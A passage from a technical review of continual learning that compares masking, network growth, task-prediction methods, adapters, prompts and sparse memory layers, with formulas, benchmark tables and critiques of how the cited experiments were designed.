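Splitting the same classes into 20 tasks instead of 10 makes each task easier, since it has five classes instead of ten, so accuracy rises when the system is given the task label. Without the label, accuracy falls because the system must choose among twice as many output layers. CSI improves both classification within a task and task selection, but most of its benefit comes from task selection.

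In *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction*, Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023) isolated the second factor more cleanly by combining HAT with 20 different detection methods on a pretrained image transformer. On ten CIFAR-100 tasks, accuracy across the methods ranged from 95.4% to 95.8% with the task label and from 48.6% to 72.8% without it.

### SupSup: one gradient for all masks

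SupSup, which stores a mask for each task over fixed random weights, can guess the task from how confident the network's output is. It measures this by the entropy of the output probabilities $p_v$:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when all answers are equally likely. For an image from an unknown task, the method takes three steps:

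1. It gives each of the $k$ masks a weight of $1/k$ and adds them up into one blended mask.
2. It runs the image through the network with the blended mask and calculates the entropy of the output.
3. It calculates the gradient of the entropy with respect to each mask's weight, and picks the mask whose weight would lower the entropy fastest if it increased.

The network then runs again with only the chosen mask. Wortsman and colleagues tested this on 2,500 digit tasks, each with its own scrambling of the pixels. Given a single image, the system had to choose among 25,000 possible answers. Its accuracy was 93.45%, compared with 94.71% for separate networks. A wrong guess about the task counts as an error, so the system must have picked the right mask at least 93.45% of the time.

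Such tasks are unusually easy to tell apart, because there is no reason to expect a mask fitted to one scrambling to produce a confident answer for images scrambled another way. Wortsman and colleagues assume that the mask for one task is statistically independent of the images from any other when they explain why a single gradient is enough.

The method also depends on spare outputs. Each task has ten digits, but the researchers gave the network many more output units, which training pushes toward low values on the task's own images. After 250 tasks, one of their networks scored 95.66% with 200 outputs and only 57.03% with 25. (A modified version of the entropy measure, which uses only the spare units' gradients, reached 88.19% with 25.)

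The system needs more evidence to tell more similar tasks apart. For 36 tasks that differed only in the rotation of the digits, in steps of 10 degrees, it used a batch of 128 images from the same task and computed several gradients, ruling out half of the remaining masks each time. It reached 96.13% accuracy. On photographs, Kim and colleagues found that the single-gradient method did worse than taking the highest output. With CIFAR-10 split into five pairs of classes, it scored 50.2% from single images, against 62.6% for the highest output and 96.6% with the task label. Wortsman and colleagues acknowledge that task inference fails when the network is overconfident for the wrong task.

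The single-gradient method takes more computation than the number of runs through the network suggests. Trying 2,500 masks one at a time would take 2,500 runs, and repeated halving would take 12 steps, while the single-gradient method takes one forward and one backward pass before the final run. But calculating the gradient for a mask's weight means going through that whole mask. In a fully connected network with a single input image, this takes about as many operations as a forward pass, so the total work still grows in proportion to the number of tasks. The method does save computation in convolutional networks, because a forward pass applies each network weight at many positions in the image.

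### Learning to recognize the task

Another approach is to train a classifier that predicts the task. *Conditional Channel Gated Networks for Task-Aware Continual Learning* (Abati, Tomczak and colleagues, 2020) combines such a classifier with a variation on HAT. HAT uses the same gates for every image in a task. In this variation, each layer has a very small gating network per task, which uses the layer's input to switch on only some of the filters for each image. After each task, the method freezes every filter that was switched on for any image in a validation set, and resets the others for later tasks.

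Without a task label, the system runs one stream of computation per task, each with that task's gates. The task classifier takes the final features from all the streams and picks a task. This classifier has to change with every new task, so it can forget. Abati and colleagues protect it with replay, using either a small store of old images or a separate image generator for each task. Replay trains only the task classifier, so it can't disturb classification within a task.

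On CIFAR-10, split into five tasks, accuracy was 96.4% with the task label and 70.1% without it, using generated images. On photographs of house numbers, it was 97.4% with the label and 83.4% without it. The result may depend on how the classes are grouped. Abati and colleagues expect the classifier to do better if one task contains cats and dogs and another contains cars and trucks than if each task mixes an animal with a vehicle, but their experiments assigned classes at random.

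After five CIFAR-10 tasks, processing an image took 5.0 million multiply-add operations with the task label and 24.9 million without it. Both are far below the 480 million that the ungated ResNet-18 needs, because the gates switch off most filters. If later tasks added operations at the same rate, the system would need as many as the ungated network after roughly 90 tasks. Storage is a bigger problem for the version with generators. Storing about 1.5 MB of real images instead gave similar accuracy on CIFAR-10 and took less than a twentieth of the space. However, a store of fixed size holds fewer images per task as tasks accumulate.

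### Comparing a task with its rivals

Lin and colleagues' own method, TPL, asks of each task whether the image is more likely to come from that task or from the others. Its score is based on the likelihood ratio

$$\frac{p_t(x)}{p_{\text{others}}(x)}$$

where $p_t$ describes how often images like $x$ occur in task $t$, and $p_{\text{others}}$ how often they occur in the rest. An ordinary detector uses only the top half, which can mislead. Suppose that some feature averages 0 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1 in task $t$ and 0.1 in the other tasks. A value of 0 is the most typical value for task $t$, but it is ten times as common among the others. A value of 1 is less typical of task $t$ but almost never occurs elsewhere, so it is much better evidence for that task.

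TPL estimates $p_t$ from the distance between an image's features and the nearest class average in the task, and $p_{\text{others}}$ from the distance to stored images from other tasks. It uses the task's highest output as a second signal. The network is a frozen pretrained transformer with small trainable modules, which HAT's masks protect. Averaged over five sequences, HAT alone scored 63.4% without task labels. The likelihood ratio raised this to 71.3%, and adding the second signal raised it to 76.2%.

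On CIFAR-100, TPL scored 76.5% with ten tasks and 76.3% with 20, so doubling the number of tasks barely lowered accuracy. Comparable HAT models on the same transformer scored 95.7% and 97.5% when given the task label, 19 to 21 points higher. Most of that gap exists because choosing among 100 classes is harder than choosing among five or ten, rather than because of continual learning. Even a network trained on all the data at once scored only 82.8% without task labels.

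TPL pays for this accuracy in several ways:

- It stores 2,000 old images for CIFAR-100. Halving the stores lowered average accuracy by only 0.7 points.
- For each task it stores a matrix of 384 × 384 numbers that describes how the features vary together, or about 0.6 MB. At 100 tasks these matrices would take 59 MB, compared with 86 MB for the transformer.
- It runs each image with every task's mask. Lin and colleagues point out that the runs can happen in parallel, but the memory for intermediate features then grows in proportion to the number of tasks.

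Growing networks can avoid choosing a task by feeding the features from all columns into one classifier that covers every class. But Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) observe in *Task-Agnostic Guided Feature Expansion for Class-Incremental Learning* that features learned for a new task may collide with the frozen old ones and cause misclassification. In Lin and colleagues' tests without pretraining, a growth method of this kind, dynamically expandable representation, averaged 54.2%, compared with 39.5% for HAT and 57.5% for TPL. With the pretrained transformer, it scored 69.8% to TPL's 76.2%, and after 20 tasks it had 69.1 million parameters to TPL's 27.7 million. Growth therefore beats plain masking when there are no task labels, but not masking with a good task detector.

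### Doing without stored images

Replay in these systems may be impossible if old data are private. Two methods from 2025 use neither stored images nor task labels at test time. *From task-aware to task-agnostic parameter isolation for incremental learning* (Vicente-Sola, Kirkland and colleagues, 2025) presents LIFES, which learns a subnetwork for each task and uses all of them at once. LIFES removes connections through which the subnetworks interfere with each other, and uses extra classifiers during training to push classes further apart. The paper reports competitive accuracy in standard tests without task labels, and the method doesn't need a pretrained network.

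SPARC, the method from *Continual Learning Beyond Experience Rehearsal and Full Model Surrogates*, also runs every image through all its sub-networks and takes the highest output. To make the outputs comparable, it rescales each task's output layer. During the last pass through a task's training data, it records the highest output for each image. It then multiplies the output layer's weights and biases by $5/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the largest recorded value that isn't an outlier. If $\eta$ is 10 for one task and 4 for another, the first task's weights shrink by half and the second's grow by a quarter, so both tasks' outputs now peak at about 5, leaving aside outliers. *Isolation and Impartial Aggregation* (2023) had earlier used a measure of energy, adjusted by a temperature setting, to make separately trained classifiers comparable.

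This correction needs no old data, but it only removes the advantage of tasks with larger outputs. No output layer ever trains on another task's images, so it can still respond strongly to them. The table compares SPARC with joint training:

| Sequence | Method | With task label | Without | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 5 tasks | SPARC | 75.5% | 49.0% | 26.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 5 tasks | Joint training | 86.2% | 70.6% | 15.6 |
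| Tiny ImageNet, 10 tasks | SPARC | 65.7% | 32.3% | 33.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 10 tasks | Joint training | 82.0% | 60.0% | 22.1 |

Joint training also loses accuracy without task labels, because it must choose among more classes. SPARC's drop is about 11 points larger on both sequences, and this difference is a rough estimate of the accuracy it loses by learning the tasks separately. Its sub-networks are small, with about a million parameters in total for five tasks, but more of them must run for each image as tasks are added.

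## Does combining growth and masking do better than either alone?

A combined method masks a network while it has free capacity and adds parameters when that capacity runs short. In the closest available comparison, one such method was more accurate than both PackNet and a progressive network and took only slightly more space than PackNet. However, much of its advantage seems to come from better masks rather than from growth, and none of the main studies compares a combined method with growth alone and masking alone using the same memory and compute.

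### When to add parameters

Some methods grow the network when it performs too poorly. Dynamically expandable networks add units if the loss stays above a threshold. Hung, Tu and colleagues (2019), in *Compacting, Picking and Growing for Unforgetting Continual Learning*, add filters if accuracy falls below a target. But a hard task can keep the loss high even when half the network is free, so these methods may add capacity unnecessarily.

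Another option is to count the free capacity directly. SECL, a method from Tousside (2025), in *Hybrid Method for Continual Learning in Convolutional Neural Networks*, checks each layer after every task. Suppose a layer started with $f_0$ filters and $f$ of them are still free. If $f$ is below $\tau f_0$, the method adds

$$\lceil \beta\,(\tau f_0 - f) \rceil$$

filters, where $\beta$ scales the addition. With 128 original filters, 20 of them free, $\tau = 0.25$ and $\beta = 1$, the layer gains 12.

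This rule doesn't require guessing how hard a task is, but the user still has to choose $\tau$. Tousside sets it lower in early layers, on the view that they learn general features and fill up less. But when Konishi and colleagues tested HAT on 20 Tiny ImageNet tasks, the early layers filled up far more than the rest of the network. A low $\tau$ in early layers could therefore delay growth in the layers that need it most.

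Growth can also depend on how new a task looks, as in the Knowledge Fusion Network. *Grow-on-Demand* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of test to language models, using a detector to determine whether a task needs new low-rank adapters. *GROWN* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) starts from a small seed network rather than a full-sized one and learns which weights to add, so it needs no separate pruning stage.

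### Keeping new units from disturbing old ones

A new unit can harm an old task only through its connections to units that the task uses. Growth methods with forward masks switch these connections off whenever they run the old task. SECL has no forward masks, so it adds a penalty to the loss instead:

$$\lambda_e \sum_g \lVert \theta_g \rVert_2$$

Each $\theta_g$ is a group of weights leading from new filters into important old ones. Because the norm is not squared, its gradient does not get smaller as the weights shrink, so training can push a whole group to exactly zero. The penalty does not apply to connections into new filters, including those from other new filters.

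### Compacting, picking and growing

The method of Hung and colleagues, usually abbreviated CPG, extends PackNet in three ways. It chooses how much to prune from an accuracy goal instead of a fixed rate, it lets each task select which old weights to reuse, and it can grow. For each new task it takes four steps:

1. It freezes all the weights that earlier tasks kept and gives each one a trainable score. Weights with scores above a threshold form a forward mask, much as in WSN.
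2. It trains these scores together with the weights that earlier pruning released.
3. If accuracy is still below the goal, it adds filters or units, resets the released weights and returns to step 2.
4. It removes a small share of the new task's weights, retrains the rest, and repeats this for as long as accuracy meets the goal. Then it freezes the survivors.

Old tasks run with their stored masks, so their outputs never change. Hung and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-100, split into 20 tasks, with a version of VGG-16. They also tested their earlier method, "pack and expand", which can grow the network but makes every task use all the old weights, as PackNet does. The table shows their results separately for the first and second halves of the task sequence.

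| Method | Tasks 1–10 | Tasks 11–20 | All tasks | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PackNet | 73.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% | 1× |
| Pack and expand | 79.0% | 75.1% | 77.1% | 2× |
| CPG | 81.9% | 79.9% | 80.9% | 1.5× |
| Separate networks | 80.6% | 76.9% | 78.8% | 20× |

PackNet's deficit against separate networks grew from 7 points to 15.5 in the second half, as its free weights ran out. Pack and expand avoided most of that loss. CPG did better still with fewer weights. It ended at 1.5 times the original network size, with 0.41 times that original size still free. Hung and colleagues attribute the difference to the growing number of frozen weights, which slow learning if a new task has to use all of them.

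The weight counts don't include the masks. With masks, normalization values and output layers, CPG took 278 MB, compared with 128 MB for one network and 2,565 MB for 20 networks. CPG's weights, at 1.5 times the size of one network, account for about 192 MB of the 278 MB, so nearly a third of the total is overhead, probably mostly masks.

Setting the accuracy goal also requires extra training. For this experiment, the researchers set it to the average accuracy of five networks fine-tuned on the same task, each starting from a randomly chosen earlier task's network. Anyone following that procedure would have to train five reference networks per task before using CPG to decide whether to grow the network. A slightly higher goal raised average accuracy to 81.7% but used up all the spare weights. The researchers also capped growth at 1.5 times the original size, so the final size depends on that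 cap as well as on the tasks.

### Dynamic generative memory

*Learning to Remember* (Ostapenko, Puscas and colleagues, 2019) uses a simpler rule with no performance threshold. After each task, its dynamic generative memory (DGM) adds as much capacity as the task reserved, so every task starts with the same amount of free space.

DGM protects an image generator rather than the classifier. The generator produces images of old classes, and the classifier trains on these along with the new data. Masking suits this setup because the class of each generated image is always chosen in advance, and that class determines which forward mask to use. The classifier then works without task labels at test time.

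One version of DGM masks units, much like HAT, and the other masks individual weights. Take a layer with $n$ inputs and $p$ output units. If a task reserves $\delta$ units, the unit version adds $\delta$ new ones, and $p$ are free again. If a task reserves $\delta$ weights, the weight version adds $\delta/n$ units, rounded up, each with $n$ incoming weights. The number of free weights is then

$$\left(p + \frac{\delta}{n}\right)n - \delta = np$$

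which is what the layer started with. For example, a layer with 100 inputs and 50 units has 5,000 weights. If a task reserves 1,200 of them, DGM adds 12 units, which brings the total to 6,200 and the free weights back to 5,000.

The formula treats $n$ as fixed. In a stack of layers, each layer also gains inputs when the layer below it grows, so the network ends up with more free weights than the rule requires. In the experiments, the weight version learned ten handwritten digits one at a time and grew from 55,800 parameters to 383,000, or 6.9 times its original size. Growth slowed a little because later tasks reused more of what earlier ones had reserved.

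Ostapenko and colleagues point out that this is still 26% smaller than the fixed generator of MeRGAN, a rival method that retrains its generator on its own old images. Accuracy was similar on the handwritten digits, at 96.46% for DGM and 97.00% for MeRGAN, and on photographs of house numbers DGM led by 74.38% to 66.78%. But the size comparison leaves out DGM's masks, which take far more space than its weights:

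| Version | Tasks | Weights | Masks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masks on units | 5 | 6.7 MB | 0.4 MB | 7.1 MB |
| Masks on units | 10 | 14.0 MB | 0.8 MB | 14.8 MB |
| Masks on weights | 5 | 1.1 MB | 3.8 MB | 4.9 MB |
| Masks on weights | 10 | 2.0 MB | 9.9 MB | 11.9 MB |

MeRGAN has 518,000 parameters, which would take about 2 MB at 32 bits each, and it needs no masks. In the weight version of DGM, the masks take up 83% of the space after ten tasks. They more than doubled when the number of tasks doubled, because each new mask covers a larger network.

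The generator was also a poor substitute for real images on harder data. After 50 ImageNet classes, DGM classified 17.8% of images correctly, compared with 29.0% for iCaRL, a replay method that stored 1,000 real images. The generator and its masks took 228 MB, while 1,000 real images would take about 5 MB, given that the full training set of 65,000 took 315 MB. DGM makes sense there only if the system is not allowed to keep any old images.

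### How large is the network after 20 tasks?

Suppose again that each task reserves a quarter of the free capacity, but that the network now grows to keep this capacity constant at one base network. Every task then gets a quarter of a base network, and after 20 tasks the total is

$$1 + 20 \times 0.25 = 6$$

base networks, including the free capacity for task 21. A full column for each task would take 20.

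The masks add to this. During task $k$ the network is $1 + 0.25(k-1)$ times the size of the base network, and a mask with one bit per weight takes 1/32 as much memory as the network if the weights have 32 bits. Over 20 tasks the sizes add up to 67.5, so the masks take 67.5/32, or about 2.1 base networks. The total training compute is proportional to the same sum, because ordinary hardware runs the whole grown network for every task.

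| Design, after 20 tasks | Weights | Masks | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One masked network that never grows | 1 | 0.6 | 20 |
| Constant free capacity, masks on weights | 6 | 2.1 | 68 |
| Constant free capacity, masks on units | 36 | under 0.1 | 269 |
| One separate column per task | 20 | – | 20 |
| Progressive columns, plain lateral connections | 210 | – | 590 |

*Weights and masks in multiples of the base network, training in full runs of the base network on one task.*

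With masks on weights, growing the network to keep its free capacity constant takes 60% less storage than separate columns but more than three times as much training. With masks on units, it takes more of both. Each layer becomes six times as wide, with six times as many inputs and outputs, so it has 36 times as many weights. The result depends heavily on how much each task reserves. If that were a tenth instead of a quarter, the unit version would be three times as wide and have nine times as many weights, less than half of what separate columns need.

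Real networks can grow faster than the one in this example. It reaches 3.5 times its original size after ten tasks, whereas Ostapenko and colleagues measured 6.9 times. At their average rate, a network would reach nearly 13 times its original size after 20 tasks.

### When growth itself causes forgetting

Without a forward mask, the whole enlarged network processes every input, so adding parameters can hurt performance on old tasks before any new data arrive. *Overcoming Growth-Induced Forgetting in Task-Agnostic Continual Learning* (Zhao, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) names this effect growth-induced forgetting and introduces SparseGrow to reduce it.

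Suppose a new unit adds $b \max(0, ax)$ to an existing output. If $a$ and $b$ start at random values, say 1 and 0.5, an input of $x = 2$ raises the output by 1 before any training. If both start at zero, the output stays the same but the unit can never learn, because the gradient for $a$ is proportional to $b$ and the gradient for $b$ is proportional to $\max(0, ax)$, both of which are zero. Starting with a random $a$ and $b = 0$ leaves the output unchanged at first and still lets the unit learn, although later training can change the old output.

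A new layer is riskier than a new unit, because everything above it receives altered signals. With ResNet-18 on four versions of a digit task with scrambled pixels, Zhao and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 66.6% without growth, 67.9% with wider layers, 42.4% with added lateral layers and 37.3% with added depth. But widening added only 1.2% to the parameter count, while the other two methods nearly doubled the network's size, so the amount of growth may explain part of the drop in accuracy.

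*SCALE* (2025) also describes how inserting layers into a pretrained language model often disturbs its internal representations and causes forgetting during further training. The paper's method freezes the old weights and initializes the new ones so that the model's behavior stays the same at first.

SparseGrow widens every layer and protects old knowledge in three steps:

1. During training, each layer learns thresholds below which it sets weights to zero. A term in the loss rewards higher thresholds, which keeps the network sparse.
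2. In the last passes over the current task's data, the method widens the layers, gives the new weights random values and trains them on that same data. By the time the next task arrives, the new weights already fit what the network is doing, and many of them are zero.
3. After each task, it adds the surviving weights to a cumulative hard mask, which blocks their gradients from then on.

A revised account, *Scalable Continual Learning for Neural Network-Based Models* (Zhao, 2025), calls the third step "gradient gating" and the partly zero starting values "sparse initialization." Both are meant to let each new task change only a small part of the network. But the second step uses only the current task's data, so it provides no check on whether the new weights alter the outputs of earlier tasks.

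These are the results after 12 versions of the digit task, without task labels:

| Method | Average accuracy | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 45.6% | −57.4 |
| Plain training, wider layers | 46.3% | −56.6 |
| Plain training, wider layers trained on current data first | 46.8% | −56.0 |
| PackNet | 51.6% | −50.5 |
| AdaptCL | 50.2% | −25.3 |
| SparseGrow | 52.6% | −20.7 |

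AdaptCL, an earlier method from the same group, prunes and freezes in much the same way but never grows the network. Most of the reduction in forgetting therefore comes from the gradient mask. Growth and the special initialization together added 2.4 points of accuracy, with a single expansion. SparseGrow still lost more than 20 points on old tasks, as expected, because it blocks gradients but has no forward masks.

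PackNet's backward transfer would be zero with its forward masks, so the reported −50.5 shows that it ran without them. SparseGrow's one-point lead is therefore over a disabled version of PackNet, and all the results come from one random seed. On DomainNet, which contains photographs, clip art and two kinds of drawing, SparseGrow led by much more, scoring 62.4% against 46.4% for plain training with wider layers. That test included no method that froze weights without growing the network, so it can't separate the effect of growth from that of the mask.

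### Against both parents

Hung and colleagues came closest to a fair test of a combined method. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet and then on five smaller tasks: birds, cars, flowers, paintings and sketches. Piggyback, the fourth method in the table, freezes the ImageNet weights and learns only a mask over them for each task.

| Method | ImageNet | Average of five later tasks | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|
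| Separate fine-tuned networks | 76.2% | 85.5% | 554 MB |
| Progressive network | 76.2% | 82.6% | 563 MB |
| PackNet | 75.7% | 81.0% | 115 MB |
| Piggyback | 76.2% | 83.4% | 121 MB |
| CPG | 75.8% | 86.1% | 121 MB |

CPG beat PackNet by five points with 5% more storage, and it beat a progressive network more than four times its size. But CPG's size of 121 MB, the same as Piggyback's, leaves little room for added filters, so most of its gain over PackNet here probably came from picking old weights and pruning to a goal. The progressive network was also much lighter than the original, because six columns with plain lateral connections would need about 21 times the weights of one column, or nearly 2 GB. The comparison doesn't include training time, which could be a serious omission because CPG repeatedly prunes and retrains.

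On CIFAR-100, where CPG did grow, PackNet had only two thirds as many weights as CPG. The researchers did not test a PackNet with 1.5 times the weights from the start, which would have shown how much growing on demand contributes. That control matters because widening alone brought HAT close to the growth method MNTDP.

Tousside reports both size and training time, on sequences of up to 200 tasks. On 200 tasks made from small ImageNet pictures, SECL grew to 127% of its original size and forgot 5.9 points on average, while its fixed-size parent forgot 16.0. CPG grew to 214%, and SECL trained faster than CPG and the other growth methods. However, Tousside also reports 29.1 points of forgetting for CPG. CPG's stored masks should make forgetting impossible, so the version tested probably differed from the original. On 20 CIFAR-100 tasks, SECL never grew, so it should have behaved much like its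 parent. SECL forgot 1.8 points and its parent forgot 2.4, so a gap that small may be noise. The gap on 200 tasks is much too large to be noise, but the comparison again lacks a fixed network that started at SECL's final size.

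## How does the choice change with large pretrained models?

Growing a large pretrained model takes far fewer new parameters, because the model already has most of the features a new task needs. A small adapter or prompt can often replace a full column. Freezing the model also protects abilities that nobody has listed or tested. Masking gets harder, because a method has to decide, without a list of old tasks, which of billions of weights are safe to change. In direct tests, the better masked updates preserve old abilities about as well as a low-rank adapter that stays switched on. But a system that can switch its adapters off can still run the original model unchanged.

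### What there is to protect

The masking methods tested on small image networks had access to the data for every task, so they could measure which weights each task used. A pretrained language model can already do arithmetic, write code and use many languages, and its developer has often not released the training data. This leaves no first task from which to calculate a mask. A method can instead freeze all the pretrained weights, use general text as a stand-in for the old tasks, or estimate which weights matter from the weights alone.

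New tasks, however, require less change to the network than they used to. In comparisons from *Is Parameter Isolation Better for Prompt-Based Continual Learning?*, RanPAC, which stops training after the first task, again did better than EASE, which adds an adapter for every task. With each dataset split into ten tasks without task labels, RanPAC scored 92.2% on CIFAR-100 and 90.3% on 200 bird species, compared with 87.8% and 84.7% for EASE.

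Learning new facts is harder on a model than learning to sort images by features it already has. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) divides questions into those a language model already answers correctly and those it gets wrong, and trains the model on the second group. The model learned the new answers but lost some of the old ones. A small training step on a new fact changes the loss on an old fact by roughly

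$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and the two $g$ terms are the gradients for the two facts. If the gradients point in opposing directions, their product is negative and the old loss rises. Most of the forgetting did fall on facts whose gradients conflicted strongly with the new ones, and similar forgetting occurred with low-rank adapters.

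The dot product of the two gradients is a sum over weights, so a mask could in principle block updates only to the weights where the gradients conflict. But that requires a gradient for each old fact, and nobody can list every fact a language model has learned.

### Separate adapters and shared adapters

With one adapter per task, switching off task $t$'s adapter removes $B_tA_tx$ from a layer's output and leaves $Wx$, exactly what the frozen model computed before. Adding an adapter per task is the current form of growing the network, and it takes little storage and optimizer memory.

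Many experiments on forgetting with LoRA train a single adapter on each task in turn and keep it active throughout. Such an adapter has few parameters, but its effect is not isolated, because the product $BA$ can change every entry of the matrix it modifies.

Evidence on how well a shared adapter protects old abilities is mixed. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds less forgetting with low-rank adapters than with full fine-tuning, and tests whether the frozen base model explains the difference. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) finds about as much forgetting with adapters as with full fine-tuning. It suggests that the models could already translate well, so even full fine-tuning didn't have to change them much. An adapter's low rank limits the kind of change it can make, but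 doesn't by itself prevent that change from affecting old knowledge.

### Routing inputs to the right adapter

Without task labels, separate adapters need a router to pick one for each input, and a router trained on every new task can itself forget. *MILE* (Muralidhara, Stricker and Schuster, 2026) avoids this with a router that needs no training. The system labels every pixel of a street scene and adds a rank-16 adapter, about 5% of the model's size, for each new kind of scene.

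A second frozen network converts each training image into a feature vector, and the system stores the average vector for each task, called a prototype. For a new image, the system computes a feature vector the same way, finds the prototype closest to it in direction, and uses that task's adapter. Each adapter is 5% of the model's size, so 20 adapters together are as large as the full model.

The table gives the average overlap between predicted and true regions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The weather sequence has five tasks and the others have three.

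| Sequence | Plain fine-tuning | Separate networks | MILE with router | MILE with task label | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day, fog, rain, snow, night | 58.9 | 59.5 | 64.1 | 64.4 | 66.9 |
| Three geographic regions | 59.8 | 68.7 | 66.9 | 67.6 | 64.6 |
| Color, infrared, grayscale | 54.4 | 73.9 | – | 72.1 | 59.8 |

Replacing the task label with the router lowered the score by less than one point, whereas drops of 20 points or more are common in class-incremental learning. Routing mistakes do less harm in these tasks because roads, cars and pedestrians appear in all of them, so a rainy image sent to the snow adapter can still get a mostly correct answer.

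MILE's lead over separate networks in bad weather is probably due to the small amount of data for each condition, since even plain fine-tuning beat the separate network on fog. Sharing weights is no advantage when inputs differ as much as color, infrared and grayscale images do. Joint training did poorly on these because its single network scored only 23.6 on infrared, compared with 60.8 for MILE.

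Sharing between adapters didn't help there either. When Muralidhara and colleagues trained the adapters in sequence rather than independently, the infrared score fell from 60.8 to 58.5. Verma and colleagues' feature transformations did benefit from starting this way on CIFAR-100, but those tasks all came from one collection of photographs.

Muralidhara and colleagues also make a rare comparison between MILE and a fixed network, DRMN, that reserves a separate set of weights for each task. DRMN fell short of its own separate reference networks by 4.2% on color images, 7.7% on infrared and 7.0% on grayscale. MILE's deficits were 2.1%, 3.6% and 2.0%. The researchers attribute DRMN's larger deficits to its limited capacity. But a shortage of weights for later tasks can't be the whole explanation, because DRMN had a deficit even on its first task. Its results also come from an earlier paper with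 weaker reference networks.

### Merging adapters and keeping them apart

A system can do without a router by adding all the adapters to the model:

$$W' = W + \sum_t c_t\,B_tA_t$$

where $c_t$ is the weight given to each adapter. The result takes no more space or computation than the original model. The drawback is that every adapter now affects every input. If one task's adapter raises a weight by 2 and another's lowers it by 2, adding them with equal weight leaves that weight where it started, and both tasks may suffer.

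O-LoRA, which *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning* (2023) introduced, tries to prevent such conflicts during training. It freezes each finished adapter and trains the next one in directions that the earlier ones don't use. *Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning* (2025), which presents a successor, writes the condition as

$$B_i^\top B_t = 0 \quad \text{for every earlier task } i$$

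The columns of $B_i$ are the directions in which adapter $i$ can change a layer's output, so the condition makes the new adapter's directions perpendicular to all the old ones. Training uses a penalty, $\lVert B_i^\top B_t \rVert_F^2$, the sum of the squared entries of that product, so the new adapter satisfies the condition only approximately.

Even exact orthogonality doesn't guarantee that old outputs stay the same. For example, the old adapter might change only the first of two output values, and the new adapter only the second. If an input from an old task used to give (3, 0) and the new adapter also responds to it, the output might become (3, 2). The first value is unchanged, but a later layer that adds the two now gets 5 instead of 3. Full protection would require either $A_tx = 0$ for every input $x$ from an old task, so that the new adapter adds nothing to the output, or a router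 that switches the new adapter off for those inputs.

Orthogonal adapters also bring saturation back. A layer with $d$ outputs has only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, and each adapter uses up to $r$ of them. With 4,096 outputs and a rank of 8, the layer has room for 512 tasks. That is far more than current experiments use, but ordinary separate adapters have no such limit.

O-LoRA's instructions also make its setting easier than most class-incremental image tests. Each instruction defines the task and lists the permitted answers, so the task can be identified from the input. In the image comparisons of *Is Parameter Isolation Better for Prompt-Based Continual Learning?*, InfLoRA, which also keeps the updates for different tasks in separate subspaces, scored 88.3% on CIFAR-100 and 80.8% on the birds, below RanPAC on both.

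### Do prompts work better in isolation?

Most prompt-based methods reserve a set of learned vectors, or prompts, for each task, which is a very small form of growth. *Is Parameter Isolation Better for Prompt-Based Continual Learning?* proposes sharing prompts across tasks. Its method, Hash, keeps a common pool of 15 prompts, and a small router for each task combines the two that best suit an image.

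Later tasks can then damage a prompt that earlier tasks rely on, so the method counts how often inputs have used each prompt and protects the most used ones in two ways. It lowers their selection scores, which spreads use across more prompts, and it multiplies their gradients by a constant between 0 and 1. This scaling is a soft gradient mask with one multiplier per prompt.

These are results after ten tasks, without task labels. Forgetting is the average drop from each task's best accuracy, in points.

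| Method | Prompts | CIFAR-100 | Forgetting | ImageNet-R | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPrompt | separate | 87.8% | 5.1 | 77.2% | 6.0 |
| HiDe-Prompt | separate | 92.6% | 1.5 | 75.1% | 4.1 |
| NoRGa | separate | 94.5% | 1.4 | 75.4% | 4.6 |
| CODA-Prompt | shared | 86.9% | 4.0 | 70.0% | 5.2 |
| Hash, no protection | shared | 88.6% | – | 77.0% | – |
| Hash | shared | 95.0% | 1.7 | 79.0% | 2.6 |

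Sharing by itself was no improvement. Without the two protections, Hash was about six points less accurate than NoRGa on CIFAR-100 and roughly level with CPrompt on ImageNet-R. Adding only the gradient mask raised its CIFAR-100 accuracy from 88.6% to 93.9%, and adding only the score penalty raised it to 94.2%. The best result therefore came from sharing with protection, and even then NoRGa's isolated prompts forgot slightly less on CIFAR-100. (Isolated prompts still forget here because the system has no task labels.)

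When the number of tasks rose from ten to 20, Hash's lead over the best isolated method grew from 0.54 to 0.95 points on CIFAR-100 but barely changed on ImageNet-R, at 1.8 points. The paper says the gap widens with more tasks, but of these two datasets, that is true only of CIFAR-100. In a run with 50 tasks, Hash's accuracy fell only slightly further.

### Sparse memory: updating a few slots in a million

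Growing the network for each task makes little sense when new knowledge arrives as a stream of facts with no task boundaries. If each fact were treated as a task, teaching a model a thousand facts would mean storing a thousand adapters and routing among them. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) instead use a gradient mask on a language model designed to suit masking.

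Before pretraining, they replace a feedforward block in the middle of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a memory layer. The layer has a million slots, each with a key and a value of 1,024 numbers. For each token, it compares a query with the keys, retrieves the 32 best matches in each of four parallel lookups, and combines their values. Each token therefore uses at most 128 of the million slots.

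To learn a fact, the method fills a batch with paraphrases of it and scores every slot that the batch uses:

$$s_i = \frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}\,\log\frac{N+1}{n_i+1}$$

Here $c_i$ is the number of times the batch retrieves slot $i$. The researchers ran $N$ batches of general web text beforehand, and $n_i$ of them retrieved slot $i$. Search engines use the same formula, TF-IDF, to find words that are distinctive of a document. With $N = 1{,}000$, a slot that all of the web-text batches retrieved scores zero, while the logarithm for a slot that none of them retrieved is about 6.9. The method trains the values of the 500 highest-scoring slots and blocks the gradients of everything else.

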